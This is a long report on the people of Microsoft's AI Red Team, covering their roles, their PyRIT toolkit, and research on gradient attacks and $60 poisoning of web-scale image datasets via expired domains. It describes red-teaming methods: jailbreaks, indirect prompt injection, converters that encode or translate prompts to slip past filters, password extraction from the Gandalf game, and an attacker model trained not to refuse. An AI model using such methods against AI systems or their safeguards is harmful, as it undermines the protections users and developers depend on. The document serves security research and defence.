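# The people of Microsoft's AI Red Team: their roles, research, talks and departures

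## How the team grew, who works on it and who has left

The Microsoft AI Red Team (AIRT) attacks the company's own AI models and products before customers get them, so that developers can fix the problems it finds. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar leads the team, and his job title is "Data Cowboy", according to Black Hat MEA's *Ram Shankar*. His colleagues run the tests and write the software and papers. Some have left to start their own companies.

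Red teaming is an established practice in computer security, which Microsoft describes broadly as emulating real adversaries to find a system's blind spots. AI red teaming means acting as an attacker or an ordinary user to find an AI system's failures. It includes ordinary users because a chatbot can give bad medical advice to someone in distress even when nobody has attacked it.

The team's work draws on adversarial machine learning, the academic study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. A standard example is an image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon after someone slightly alters the picture. Language models brought other kinds of attack, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that makes a model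 depart from its task. It is called indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or a job applicant's CV. The team calls each of its engagements an operation, and one operation may cover several products.

### From classical models to generative AI

Microsoft and the team's founder, Siva Kumar, both say it was established in 2018; he gives the year in his April 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives 2019 as the year he launched it. This report uses 2018 because the company and the founder agree, and neither has an obvious reason to get the year wrong.

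The field was tiny then. Siva Kumar told CSO Online about a running joke that everyone in it could have fit on a 14-foot catamaran. Hyrum Anderson, who helped found the team, later went to Robust Intelligence and Cisco. The early team first targeted classical machine-learning models, which sort images or score transactions rather than write text, and attacked them much as security teams attacked any other system. Siva Kumar told SC Media that the team's mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary. The team also chose to publish its process, tools and catalogue of the failures it had found.

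That experience lost much of its value when the team got access to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, before the public release of ChatGPT in 2022. Siva Kumar writes that the tools, catalogue and procedures all stopped working, and that the team had to reconsider what counted as an attack on an AI system, who would carry one out and what harm it could do. The attacker might now be a bored teenager with no technical skill, and the harm might be a recipe for a biological weapon or a reply that makes a grieving person feel worse. Security engineers are not specially trained to judge either kind of harm.

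According to Microsoft, Siva Kumar began in the traditional way, by gathering cybersecurity experts. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers from around the company in studying whether generative models could do harm, either through deliberate misuse or through flaws that training and evaluation had missed. The two groups then combined into a broader red team covering both security and harm to society. The phrase "interdisciplinary experts", which Microsoft's shorter accounts apply to the team of 2018, fits this later team better than the one Siva Kumar first put together.

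He told SC Media's readers that by April 2025 the team had tested every flagship model on Azure OpenAI (the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models), every flagship Copilot (Microsoft's AI assistants) and every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small models. Its members included specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology, as well as military veterans, people without a college degree and people who had been to prison.

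### Counting operations and people

The best figure for the team's output is over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024, reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) had already given a higher number in October 2024. It introduced the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, the team's open-source software for automating red teaming, and reported that the team had used it in "100+" operations.

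These two figures are hard to reconcile, because the operations that used PyRIT cannot outnumber all the team's operations. "Over 80" could technically include a hundred, but a team with a hundred operations would be unlikely to report it that way. The lower figure deserves more trust because Bullwinkel and colleagues count operations and products separately. Most likely the PyRIT paper gives the number of products as the number of operations. Siva Kumar's "more than 100" in the SC Media column refers to applications, which fits this reading. He was still using the phrase to advertise a talk at Black Hat MEA in December 2025, so the public count had gone at least a year without an update, and the true number is presumably a good deal higher.

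There seems to be no published headcount. The nearest thing to one is a remark in the SC Media column that team members are fluent in 17 languages and that 95 percent of them speak more than one. If that percentage is rounded to the nearest whole number, the team had at least 19 people, because 18 out of 19 rounds to 95 percent and no smaller team can produce that figure. But the columnist may have rounded more loosely, and the percentage doesn't show how much larger than 19 the team was.

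Author lists are the other available evidence. The PyRIT paper has 20 authors, and the lessons paper, three months later, has 26. Eighteen people are on both lists. Charlotte Siska and Christian Seifert are only on the first, and the second adds eight people: Saphir Qi, Eugenia Kim, Justin Song, Keegan Hines, Daniel Jones, Giorgio Severi, Sam Vaughan and Mark Russinovich.

These author lists don't establish that a team of 20 lost two people and hired eight. An author list records who contributed to a paper, so it can include executives and colleagues from neighbouring groups, or omit a tester who was busy with an operation that month. Russinovich is the clearest example, since he is the chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and not a member of the team's staff. The lists do show that a group of roughly this size was working together on the team's publications at the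 end of 2024, but not who reported to whom or when anyone arrived.

### Operations, tooling and research

Tori Westerhoff gave the clearest description of the team's structure in an August 2025 interview, Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. She said the team has three pillars. She leads one, operations, and she placed her fellow guest, the engineer Roman Lutz, in another. She did not name the third in her introduction, but it is almost certainly research, because Microsoft Ignite's *Amanda Minnich*, a speaker biography from November 2024, lists Minnich as the manager of a unit within the team called Long-Term Ops and Research.

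Westerhoff's operations group does the team's testing. It covers generative AI from anywhere in Microsoft that the company considers high-risk, whether a bare model, a single feature or a whole system. The group looks for ordinary security flaws and for signs that a model could act beyond human control. It also checks whether the AI could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

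Westerhoff's background shows how far the hiring had moved from the security experts of 2018. She studied neuroscience, took an MBA and started her career as a national security consultant whose clients, according to RAISE's *How Microsoft Blends Safety and Security in AI Red Teaming*, included the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Earlier at Microsoft, she worked on people analytics and on making money from augmented and virtual reality. She argued on Talk Python that such a background is relevant because testers interact with these models largely through language. Social engineering or a switch of language or culture may succeed there, she said, and the usual security tools are less useful. Her latest confirmed title is principal director, which appears in Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*.

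The tooling engineers watch what operations does and automate the tedious parts, according to Lutz, a software engineer by training. He started with hackathons on bias in machine learning, moved into Microsoft's work on responsible AI and then joined the red team, where he spends most of his day on PyRIT. In August 2025 he described himself as an engineer on the tooling side. Westerhoff said the pillars feed one another in a cycle. She joked that the team is never doing what it was doing three months before, and she saw a particular difficulty for Lutz's colleagues, who have to automate tests while the questions those tests must answer keep changing.

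Minnich has the longest research record of the people whose careers are public. She holds a biology degree from Berkeley and a master's and doctorate in computer science from the University of New Mexico. Before Microsoft, according to Black Hat's *Amanda Minnich* (2024), she used machine learning to classify malware at Sandia National Laboratories and at the security company Mandiant, and at Twitter she looked for foreign interference in elections by studying clusters of linked accounts. That biography, from August 2024, gives her title as senior red team TL, presumably for technical lead. By November she was a principal research manager with her own unit. She may have been promoted in between, but speakers' biographies are often months out of date, so the change could be older. Her unit's name also suggests that operations and research overlap, and according to her biography she has worked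 as both an operator and a researcher.

Blake Bullwinkel probably belongs to Minnich's unit too, because his work matches the unit's, though nothing cited here names him as a member. Microsoft's *Blake Bullwinkel posts* describes him as a researcher on the team who studies how generative models behave under attack, to reduce near-term risks and inform the design of sturdier systems later. He is first author of the lessons paper.

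Pete Bryan's position is less clear. BruCON, a security conference, billed him in 2024 as the person who "leads Microsoft's AI Red Team", and The Org's *Pete Bryan* lists him as a principal AI security research manager and AI Red Team lead. But Siva Kumar founded the team, and both he and Black Hat MEA say he leads it. Bryan was probably one of several leads at different levels. RAISE lists Westerhoff as head of "AI Safety Red Teaming", Minnich was a technical lead before she was a manager, and a conference organiser could easily omit the words that distinguish one lead from another. Bryan has since had an adviser's title. The Org is a third-party directory and weak evidence for a current job, but it is more useful on his background. It lists a computer science degree from Aston University, a period managing threat research for Sentinel (Microsoft's security-monitoring service), and work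 on MSTICPy (a code library for security analysts).

Much less information is available about the rest. Richard Lundeen and Nina Chikanov co-wrote both papers. Lundeen is listed fourth of the 20 PyRIT authors, which suggests a large share in the software if the order reflects contribution. Eugenia Kim and Giorgio Severi first appear on the lessons paper. The job titles of all four are unconfirmed, and authorship alone doesn't show whether they work in operations, tooling or research.

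### Departures

Will Pearce left before the team's generative AI work became public. BSidesLV's *Will Pearce*, from the 2019 Las Vegas security conference, lists him at the consultancy Silent Break Security, where he researched malware and the use of machine learning in attacks. He then became red team lead for Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy ML group, where, according to InfoconDB's *Will Pearce*, he ran attacks on AI systems at Microsoft and with partners, developed assessment methods, built tools and did research. By the time Swiss Cyber Storm (2022) listed him as a speaker, he had moved to the AI red team at the chipmaker NVIDIA. His time at Microsoft therefore fell between 2019 and 2022.

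Both of Pearce's later speaker biographies give his Microsoft group's name as Azure Trustworthy ML, not AI Red Team. They describe the same kind of work, so he belongs in the team's early history, but they aren't enough evidence to establish exactly how the two names relate. Pearce went on to co-found Dreadnode, which builds tools for attacking and testing AI systems.

Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda followed him there. He was the fifth author of the PyRIT paper and a co-author of the lessons paper, both as a Microsoft employee. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) lists all three authors at Dreadnode, with company email addresses, so he moved within the sixteen months after January 2025. He had probably been at Microsoft a long time, since the same paper credits Counterfit, a Microsoft tool for attacking classical models, to Dheekonda and co-authors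 in 2021. If so, he was there during the change from classical models to generative ones.

Gary Lopez, who publishes as Gary D. Lopez Munoz, is the first author of the PyRIT paper. He came from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, where, according to Black Hat's *Gary Lopez*, he built malware analysis tools and worked on protecting the control systems of critical infrastructure. In August 2024 he was a security researcher on the team and a graduate student in applied intelligence at Georgetown University. He and Minnich were listed as members of the Microsoft AI Red Team when they taught Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice* (2025) on 1 and 2 April of that year. By March 2026, after four years at Microsoft, he had founded a company called Tinycode.

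So he left during those eleven months, or slightly earlier if the organisers had fixed the April billing well in advance. Counting back four years puts his arrival in 2021 or early 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

Lopez and Dheekonda, who were both central to PyRIT, left the team in roughly the same period. The available dates are too imprecise to show which of them left first, or to support an explanation such as talent draining out of large companies or a rift over tools. The table lists the positions supported by the evidence. Its third column gives the dates of the earliest and latest evidence, and most people will have joined before the earliest date.

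| Person | Role at Microsoft | On record there | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tori Westerhoff | Leads operations | October 2024 to August 2025 | Principal director, AI Red Team |
| Roman Lutz | Engineer, tooling | October 2024 to August 2025 | The same |
| Amanda Minnich | Manages Long-Term Ops and Research | August 2024 to July 2026 | Principal research manager (title of November 2024) |
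| Blake Bullwinkel | Researcher | October 2024 to July 2026 | The same |
| Pete Bryan | Research manager and a lead | 2024 to January 2025, later as adviser | Adviser |
| Will Pearce | Red team lead, Azure Trustworthy ML | Between 2019 and 2022 | Co-founder, Dreadnode |
| Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda | Co-author of PyRIT | Probably 2021 to January 2025 | Dreadnode |
| Gary Lopez | Security researcher, first author of PyRIT | About 2021 to April 2025 | Founder, Tinycode |

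### The External Red Team Alliance

The team's most recent growth has come from people outside Microsoft's staff. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) announced an External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026, presenting it as a formal extension of the team. He argued that many of the most dangerous failures of advanced AI require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single company's staff can cover. In the previous year's column he had emphasized his team's 17 languages, but he now wrote that outside expertise was in many cases essential.

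The alliance has two parts, which enlarge the team in very different ways. In the first, Microsoft has given unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents. The labs choose their own questions and owe the company no particular results. Some are studying how attackers could manipulate or abuse AI systems, and others are studying how AI could help people defend computer networks. The funding does not directly add testers to the team's operations.

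The alliance's second part is a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can join in red teaming when the staff lack knowledge of an attack, a language or a technical field. The announcement doesn't include the number of specialists who have signed up or the size of the gifts, so the number of labs is the only measure of the alliance's scale for now. Two academics, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, supported the announcement. Ravindran said he expects more capable models to create new risks in places with few resources, and that small academic groups there can study those risks locally.

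The post ends by thanking sixteen people by name, which is the latest evidence of who was still involved. Six of them co-wrote the lessons paper: Minnich, Bullwinkel, Kim, Severi, Qi and Vaughan. All six were very probably still at Microsoft in July 2026, eighteen months after that paper. Like an author list, the list of thanks can't be used as a staff list, because it includes people from other departments. One of the sixteen, Steph Ballard, is Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, according to UW Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026). Her job involves setting baseline requirements for the company's AI developers.

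A missing name also does not mean that someone had left. Westerhoff, Lutz, Bryan, Lundeen and Chikanov are not named in the acknowledgements, but people who run operations or maintain software would have had little reason to work on a programme of gifts to universities.

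## Hyrum Anderson: from the first red team to Robust Intelligence and Cisco

Anderson came to the red team from machine learning rather than hacking. He has two engineering degrees from Brigham Young University and a doctorate from the University of Washington, where he focused on signal processing and machine learning. He then directed security research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories, according to Foresight Institute's *Hyrum Anderson*. The security company Mandiant hired him for a new data science team. In *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), an episode of the Microsoft podcast Security Unlocked, he recalled a Mandiant colleague telling him that they didn't really know what to do with him. He later became chief scientist at Endgame, another security company.

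Anderson's interest in attacking models began around 2015 with malware. He wanted to know how an attacker could get past an anti-malware product if the attacker knew it was a machine-learning model. Microsoft hired him around the end of 2019 as Principal Architect in its Azure Trustworthy ML group. By early 2023 he had moved to Robust Intelligence, a start-up that tested and protected AI models, and RSA Conference's *Hyrum Anderson* lists him as the start-up's chief technology officer that April. Cisco bought the company in October 2024.

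He is still at Cisco, but two company pages give different titles for him. Cisco's *Hyrum Anderson*, where his latest article is from August 2025, lists him as Director, Security and AI Engineering. *Hyrum Anderson's Blog Posts*, on the website of Cisco's subsidiary Splunk, lists him as Senior Director of AI & Security. The senior title is probably the newer one.

### Who founded the team

Cisco's biography says Anderson "founded" Microsoft's AI Red Team and chaired its governing board. The Foresight Institute's biography says he "organized" the team and, as chair of the board, oversaw its first exercises on production systems. Splunk's biography calls him a "founding member", and the RSA Conference's makes no such claim.

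The best evidence is Anderson's own account from June 2021, when he still worked at Microsoft. He told Security Unlocked that Siva Kumar "has led this effort" and had championed it inside the company for several years before Anderson arrived. Anderson said he had joined about eighteen months before the interview to co-lead the effort. That puts his arrival around December 2019, after the 2018 founding date Microsoft gives.

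In Afternoon Cyber Tea's *AI* (2023), an interview with both men, Siva Kumar said he was just putting the team together in 2019 and pitching the idea to colleagues. So 2018 may mark the start of his effort rather than of a staffed team. The host introduced Siva Kumar as the founder with Anderson on the line, and Anderson later spoke of joining work that Siva Kumar had been doing for years, so the interview doesn't support the claim that Anderson founded the team.

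"Founding member" is therefore a fair description, but "founded" overstates his role. The stronger word does have some basis, since Anderson said that when he started, "I was the red team", meaning he was the only machine-learning specialist doing the attacks. The claim about the governing board is also plausible, but the only evidence for it is two biographies that probably both came from him.

In the 2021 interview, Anderson said that the Azure Trustworthy ML group, which he led, had a red team and a side that built defences. Will Pearce led the red team, so in 2021 the AI Red Team was part of Anderson's group.

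### Attacks on classical models

In his first engagement at Microsoft, Anderson accompanied the red team that tested Azure's ordinary security. He told its members what a machine-learning model might look like from the outside. They found one, he worked out how to break it, and they completed the operation. Anderson said that by 2021 Pearce could do the whole job alone, because Pearce understood both security operations and machine learning.

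Anderson publicly described an early exercise that is very likely the same one. According to SoS-VO's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, the target was an automated system that assigned hardware to customers' requests for cloud computing. The red team built an offline copy of the system and searched for inputs it handled badly. Without stealing data or breaking into a server, an attacker could have used some of those inputs to cause a denial of service, in which legitimate customers can't get the computing they need.

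He presented that exercise in February 2021 at Enigma, a security conference. The abstract of *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) contrasts more than 2,300 academic papers from six years with a survey in which almost 90 percent of organisations said they weren't equipped to protect their models. That survey is presumably the one Microsoft cited when it released Counterfit, in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools. The sample was small, and Microsoft, which ran the survey, was about to release its own tool.

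Counterfit began as a collection of scripts, each written to attack one model. It became a command-line program that could run published attack algorithms against many models, wherever they were hosted and whether they took text, images or other data. A tester could use it to copy a model or make it misclassify something, and could repeat the scan later to see whether a fix had worked. The program also logged each attack for the developers. Microsoft used it routinely in red team operations and was trying it on models still in development.

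A later history by Microsoft says the company open-sourced Counterfit in 2020. This must be a mistake, since the release announcement cites a report from January 2021 and Redmondmag's *Microsoft Counterfit Tool* (2021) covered the release on 4 May 2021. By December, when it published *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), Microsoft was issuing updates to Counterfit along with a framework for assessing AI security risks.

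Anderson was probably Counterfit's manager and spokesman. The host of Security Unlocked said that Pearce first built the tool for himself, and Anderson, who praised Pearce highly, didn't dispute this. Dheekonda is also credited for the tool. Redmondmag names Anderson only as a presenter at a webinar about it.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many of the algorithms in such tools depend on gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For a picture, it has a number for every pixel. The attacker shifts each pixel a little in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely, and repeats this until the model makes the mistake. The altered panda is a typical result. The attacker needs the model's internals to calculate the gradient exactly, and usually needs a great many queries to estimate it.

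In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that criminals mostly don't use gradients. The paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, where people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess. The group first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. It then asked a security company for data from a working detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords.

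In July 2022 alone, that detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which human analysts then had to check. According to the slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest by hand, and the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The tricks on those pages had been known for decades and required no knowledge of the model, but they still worked on a modern deep-learning system.

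This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses more sophisticated ones, because the researchers looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. If a gradient attack had made the detector confidently wrong about a page, the analysts would never have seen it. The data also came from one company in one month. In the slides, the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

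The paper's other two cases support the economic side of its argument. Facebook detects spam with several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. A spammer has to get past every layer and gets no immediate feedback to learn from. Many academic attacks assume direct access to a single model, which is a much easier target.

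The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers commonly measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries. By that measure, the winners' attack took just over half the effort of the third-place team's, although it may have taken them far more time.

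A literature review found the same neglect of costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Just three gave a cost in dollars, and none of the measurements included human effort. The paper therefore recommended that researchers model whole systems and realistic costs, and that companies make their systems easier to study.

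Anderson had already made much of this case on Security Unlocked. He distinguished a risk, which is a weakness someone could exploit, from a threat, which is someone actually exploiting it. People who slip banned posts past a content filter may not know they are fooling a model. He expected them to start using algorithms once better security made guessing harder, perhaps in one year or in five.

Five years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that watch networks for intruders, still says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against these systems. It takes this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors rather than from a new search. Anderson's old team has since applied the argument to generative AI.

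Anderson kept working on the phishing question after the paper. At the 2023 RSA Conference, he and his co-author Kevin Roundy of Norton presented 11 evasion tactics then in use, according to Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*.

### Sixty dollars' worth of poison

Research on data poisoning had a similar gap. Researchers had written hundreds of papers on what an attacker could do after changing a model's training data, and in most of them they assumed that the attacker could get access to the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether attackers could get that access in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Anderson, at Robust Intelligence, and Pearce, at NVIDIA, are two of the nine authors, so they did this work after leaving Microsoft.

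Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites. If a site's domain expires, whoever buys it controls what later downloaders receive from it, even though the list hasn't changed. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of images. They found that all ten datasets they studied were vulnerable. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

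A second attack exploits the regular snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently.

The researchers bought a few expired domains listed in each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor and counted the requests. They never poisoned a public dataset, but over six months they identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To measure the possible damage, they altered 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of it, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60 percent of trials. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

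They also looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. The one suspicious domain in their first search belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. By the reasoning of the gradients paper, the most likely reason nobody seems to use such a cheap attack is that criminals had no obvious way to profit from a misclassified picture. That could change depending on what people use the models for.

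The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the recommended integrity check, which compares a digital fingerprint of each downloaded file with one taken when the dataset was made. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized pictures. The researchers also added support for the check to the most popular download tool and warned Wikipedia about the timing problem. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared still came without fingerprints.

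Siva Kumar later said on Afternoon Cyber Tea that it takes only $60 to poison Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. That overstates the result, since $60 was the cost of poisoning 0.01% of certain image datasets.

### *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*

Anderson and Siva Kumar had worked together on these problems since 2016 or 2017, and in 2023 they published a book about them for general readers. Its title refers to the opening scene, in which someone stands in a Seattle park with a stop sign that has a few stickers on it, waiting for a car to pass. The book's thesis, as Anderson put it on Afternoon Cyber Tea, is that people who adopt AI also adopt its risks, mostly without knowing what they are.

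One of its themes is excessive trust. Anderson said people see a system do one thing well and assume it will do well at things nobody designed it for. His example was a robot that people have learned to rely on for directions and keep following when conditions are no longer normal. An attacker can exploit the same trust by manipulating the system even in tasks it does well.

He compared AI security in 2023 to internet security in 1999, when teenagers were breaking into government computers and knocking major websites offline, and said that nobody should have stayed off the internet because of those attacks. He didn't advise companies to avoid AI either. He mostly recommended ordinary security practices, such as deciding which data a system may use and what it may do automatically.

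The two men wrote the book before ChatGPT, so its cases involve earlier machine learning systems. By the time of the interview, Anderson said jailbreaks and prompt injection were the attacks on everyone's mind. He also wanted companies to automate simple checks on their models, as they do with other software, and keep human experts for the creative attacks. This was a sensible proposal, though it was close to what Robust Intelligence sold.

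### The case for a security model

Cisco built two efforts partly on Robust Intelligence: AI Defense, a line of products for protecting AI systems, and Foundation AI, a research group. Robust Intelligence's earlier research included a method that uses one language model to automatically find jailbreaks for another. In 2025, Anderson wrote posts for Cisco about protection against malicious AI files, an update to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and a partnership with Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

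In *Swiss Army LLMs Won't Protect You. Purpose-Built Cybersecurity AI Will*, Anderson makes his most contestable argument, that security teams need their own language models. He says general models are about 80 percent accurate, but some security decisions, such as cutting off a compromised network, must be nearly perfect. He argues that a smaller specialised model would be more predictable, cheaper and faster, and that a company could run it on its own computers instead of sending sensitive logs to an outside provider. His main example is Cisco's own model, so the essay is partly an advertisement.

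He is listed fourteenth of 18 authors on the report about that model, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025). The team made the model, Foundation-Sec-8B, by training Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, further on about five billion tokens (word fragments) of cybersecurity text. They tested it on four sets of security questions. One set, root-cause mapping, involves matching a reported software flaw to the type of weakness behind it, and the other three are multiple-choice tests.

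| Model | Root-cause mapping | Threat intelligence | CyberMetric | SecBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 72.0% | 66.2% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 63.0% | 62.3% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 70.9% | 67.8% | 91.8% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.9% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| SecGemini | 86.1% | 86.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

The extra training clearly helped with root causes but did little elsewhere, and on SecBench the model scored slightly below the one it started from. It also lost 2.4 points on a test of general knowledge. On root causes, it leads the much larger Llama by about one point, which is less than the variation between runs. The results are respectable for a model of its size, but they don't show that specialized models beat general ones at security. Even the better of its two threat-intelligence scores is below the 80 percent that Anderson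 considers inadequate.

Cisco has since improved the model. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) introduced a version that can hold a conversation, and *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) introduced one that reasons before it answers. The reasoning version scored 75.3 percent on root causes, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model fifteen times its size, scored 71.2 percent. The reasoning version was about two points behind on the threat-intelligence questions.

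One argument for general models is that SecGemini beat Cisco's first model by 14 points on one test and 20 on the other. Google built SecGemini from Gemini Flash, a general model, and gave it reasoning and access to live threat intelligence. Cisco's own actions in 2026 also support the argument. In *Shields up*, Cisco writes that it worked with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and that experience with these models changed how it expects attackers to behave. A large general model adapted for security may well be better than a small one trained for it. Anderson's practical points about privacy and cost are stronger, because a company that can't send its logs outside can still run an 8-billion-parameter model on its own computers.

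## Building the toolkit, running the tests and teaching others

Gary Lopez, Roman Lutz and their colleagues built most of PyRIT, the team's software for automating red teaming. Lopez created it, according to the RSA Conference, and he is first author of the PyRIT paper, which supports that account. Lutz helps maintain it and introduced it to beginners at a Seattle conference in November 2025, according to PyData's *Roman Lutz* (2025).

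The toolkit began as a set of one-off scripts. Lutz said on Talk Python that he and his colleagues wanted to stop copying prompts out of a spreadsheet and sending them by hand. They put the prompts in a database so that a single command could resend everything the team had tried. Later they used language models to write new attacks and judge the replies.

### One test, from prompt to verdict

By October 2024 the toolkit had six components. To test whether a new chatbot will write hate speech, a tester starts with a dataset of prompts that includes harmful requests and templates for known jailbreaks. Each template has a gap for the request.

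A converter then changes the prompt, for example by translating, encoding or rephrasing it, or by turning it into an image or speech. Lutz said some of the simplest changes still work, probably because many content filters are tuned to plain English. Converters are easy to write, so they are the most popular contribution from outside programmers.

The target is whatever receives the prompt. It can be a model on its own, a web app that PyRIT operates through an automated browser, or an AI assistant that reads an email PyRIT sends. Lutz prefers to test a product the way its customers use it. If someone forgot to connect the app to the new model, for example, a tester who went straight to that model would be testing one that customers aren't using.

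A scorer labels the reply as a success or failure, gives it a grade or puts it in a category. Memory stores the whole exchange, including each prompt as it was before conversion, so that people can read the records without decoding them. The orchestrator runs the other parts. In the simplest case, it sends a list of prompts once. In a longer attack, one model writes a prompt, receives the reply and its score, and writes another prompt until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit.

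Ordinary commercial models tend to refuse to write attacks, so Microsoft gave one extra training so that it would comply. The model that scores replies also has to process harmful text without refusing. Lutz said the company doesn't share its attacking model because doing so would make people less safe. Outsiders can download the toolkit but have to find their own attacking model, so their results may be weaker than Microsoft's.

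### A password game and a real release

Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the PyRIT toolkit on Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera. In the game, a chatbot guards a password, and each of ten levels adds defences. PyRIT used GPT-4o to write the attacks and got the passwords for levels 1 to 4.

This proves very little. Lakera designed the game for practice, and the first levels are the easiest. The researchers also gave the attacking model a written strategy, including a specific trick for getting around the defences, so the model didn't work out the whole attack by itself. They report no success rate and no comparison with a human player or another tool.

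The published conversations also contain scoring mistakes. At level 3, the automatic scorer recorded a success even though the chatbot had left a letter out of the password. In one level 2 conversation, it recorded a success when the chatbot had only listed which letters the password contained. A person could have guessed the password in both cases, but the scorer was meant to check whether the chatbot had revealed it.

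The toolkit's use on Microsoft's Phi-3 models is better evidence. Over six weeks the team prepared hundreds of prompts and tested candidate versions in 15 categories of harm, imitating both an unskilled attacker and one who knew the common tricks. Developers retrained the models after each round, and harmful replies fell in every category. But the team still tested the more skilled multi-turn attacks by hand. The published percentages also don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the prompts were written to provoke bad answers.

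### Why an 80 percent judge misleads

Lutz called scoring arguably one of the hardest problems in automated red teaming. He told Talk Python that "the last thing you want" is a score about 80 percent accurate, because someone then has to check everything by hand.

Suppose a test produces 1,000 replies, 20 of them harmful, and an automatic judge correctly labels 80 percent of both the harmful and the harmless replies.

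| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 flagged replies are actually harmful, or about one in 13. Someone who relied on the judge's count would report a failure rate of 21 percent, when the true rate is 2 percent. The judge also passed four harmful replies, which can be found only by reading the other 788. A judge that passed every reply would be 98 percent accurate on this set while catching none of the harmful ones.

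The problem is worst when harmful replies are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 replies were harmful, four out of five flags would be correct. Lutz slightly overstates the case, because a red team that only needs some examples to show the developers would find 16 after reading 212 replies instead of all 1,000. His objection holds if the team wants to measure how often a product fails or needs to find every case.

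PyRIT can partly remedy this by combining scores. A reply might count as a success only if one scorer classifies it as a non-refusal and another detects violent content in it. If 900 of the 980 harmless replies were refusals and the first scorer identified them all, the second would wrongly flag 16 of the remaining 80. Half of the flags would then be correct, though the judge would still miss four harmful replies.

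The toolkit also lets testers approve, edit or replace a prompt before it is sent, and score the reply themselves instead of leaving that to the model. Lutz recommends stepping in this way early in a test, when nobody knows the system well, and for new or vaguely defined harms.

Human scoring has its own drawback, because people have to read the material. Tori Westerhoff said on the same programme that some of it is harrowing, and that testers move between such material, national security scenarios and ordinary data theft in a single day. Her group therefore uses PyRIT for the first broad sweep and has people test further where the results suggest a weakness.

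### From PyRIT to RAMPART

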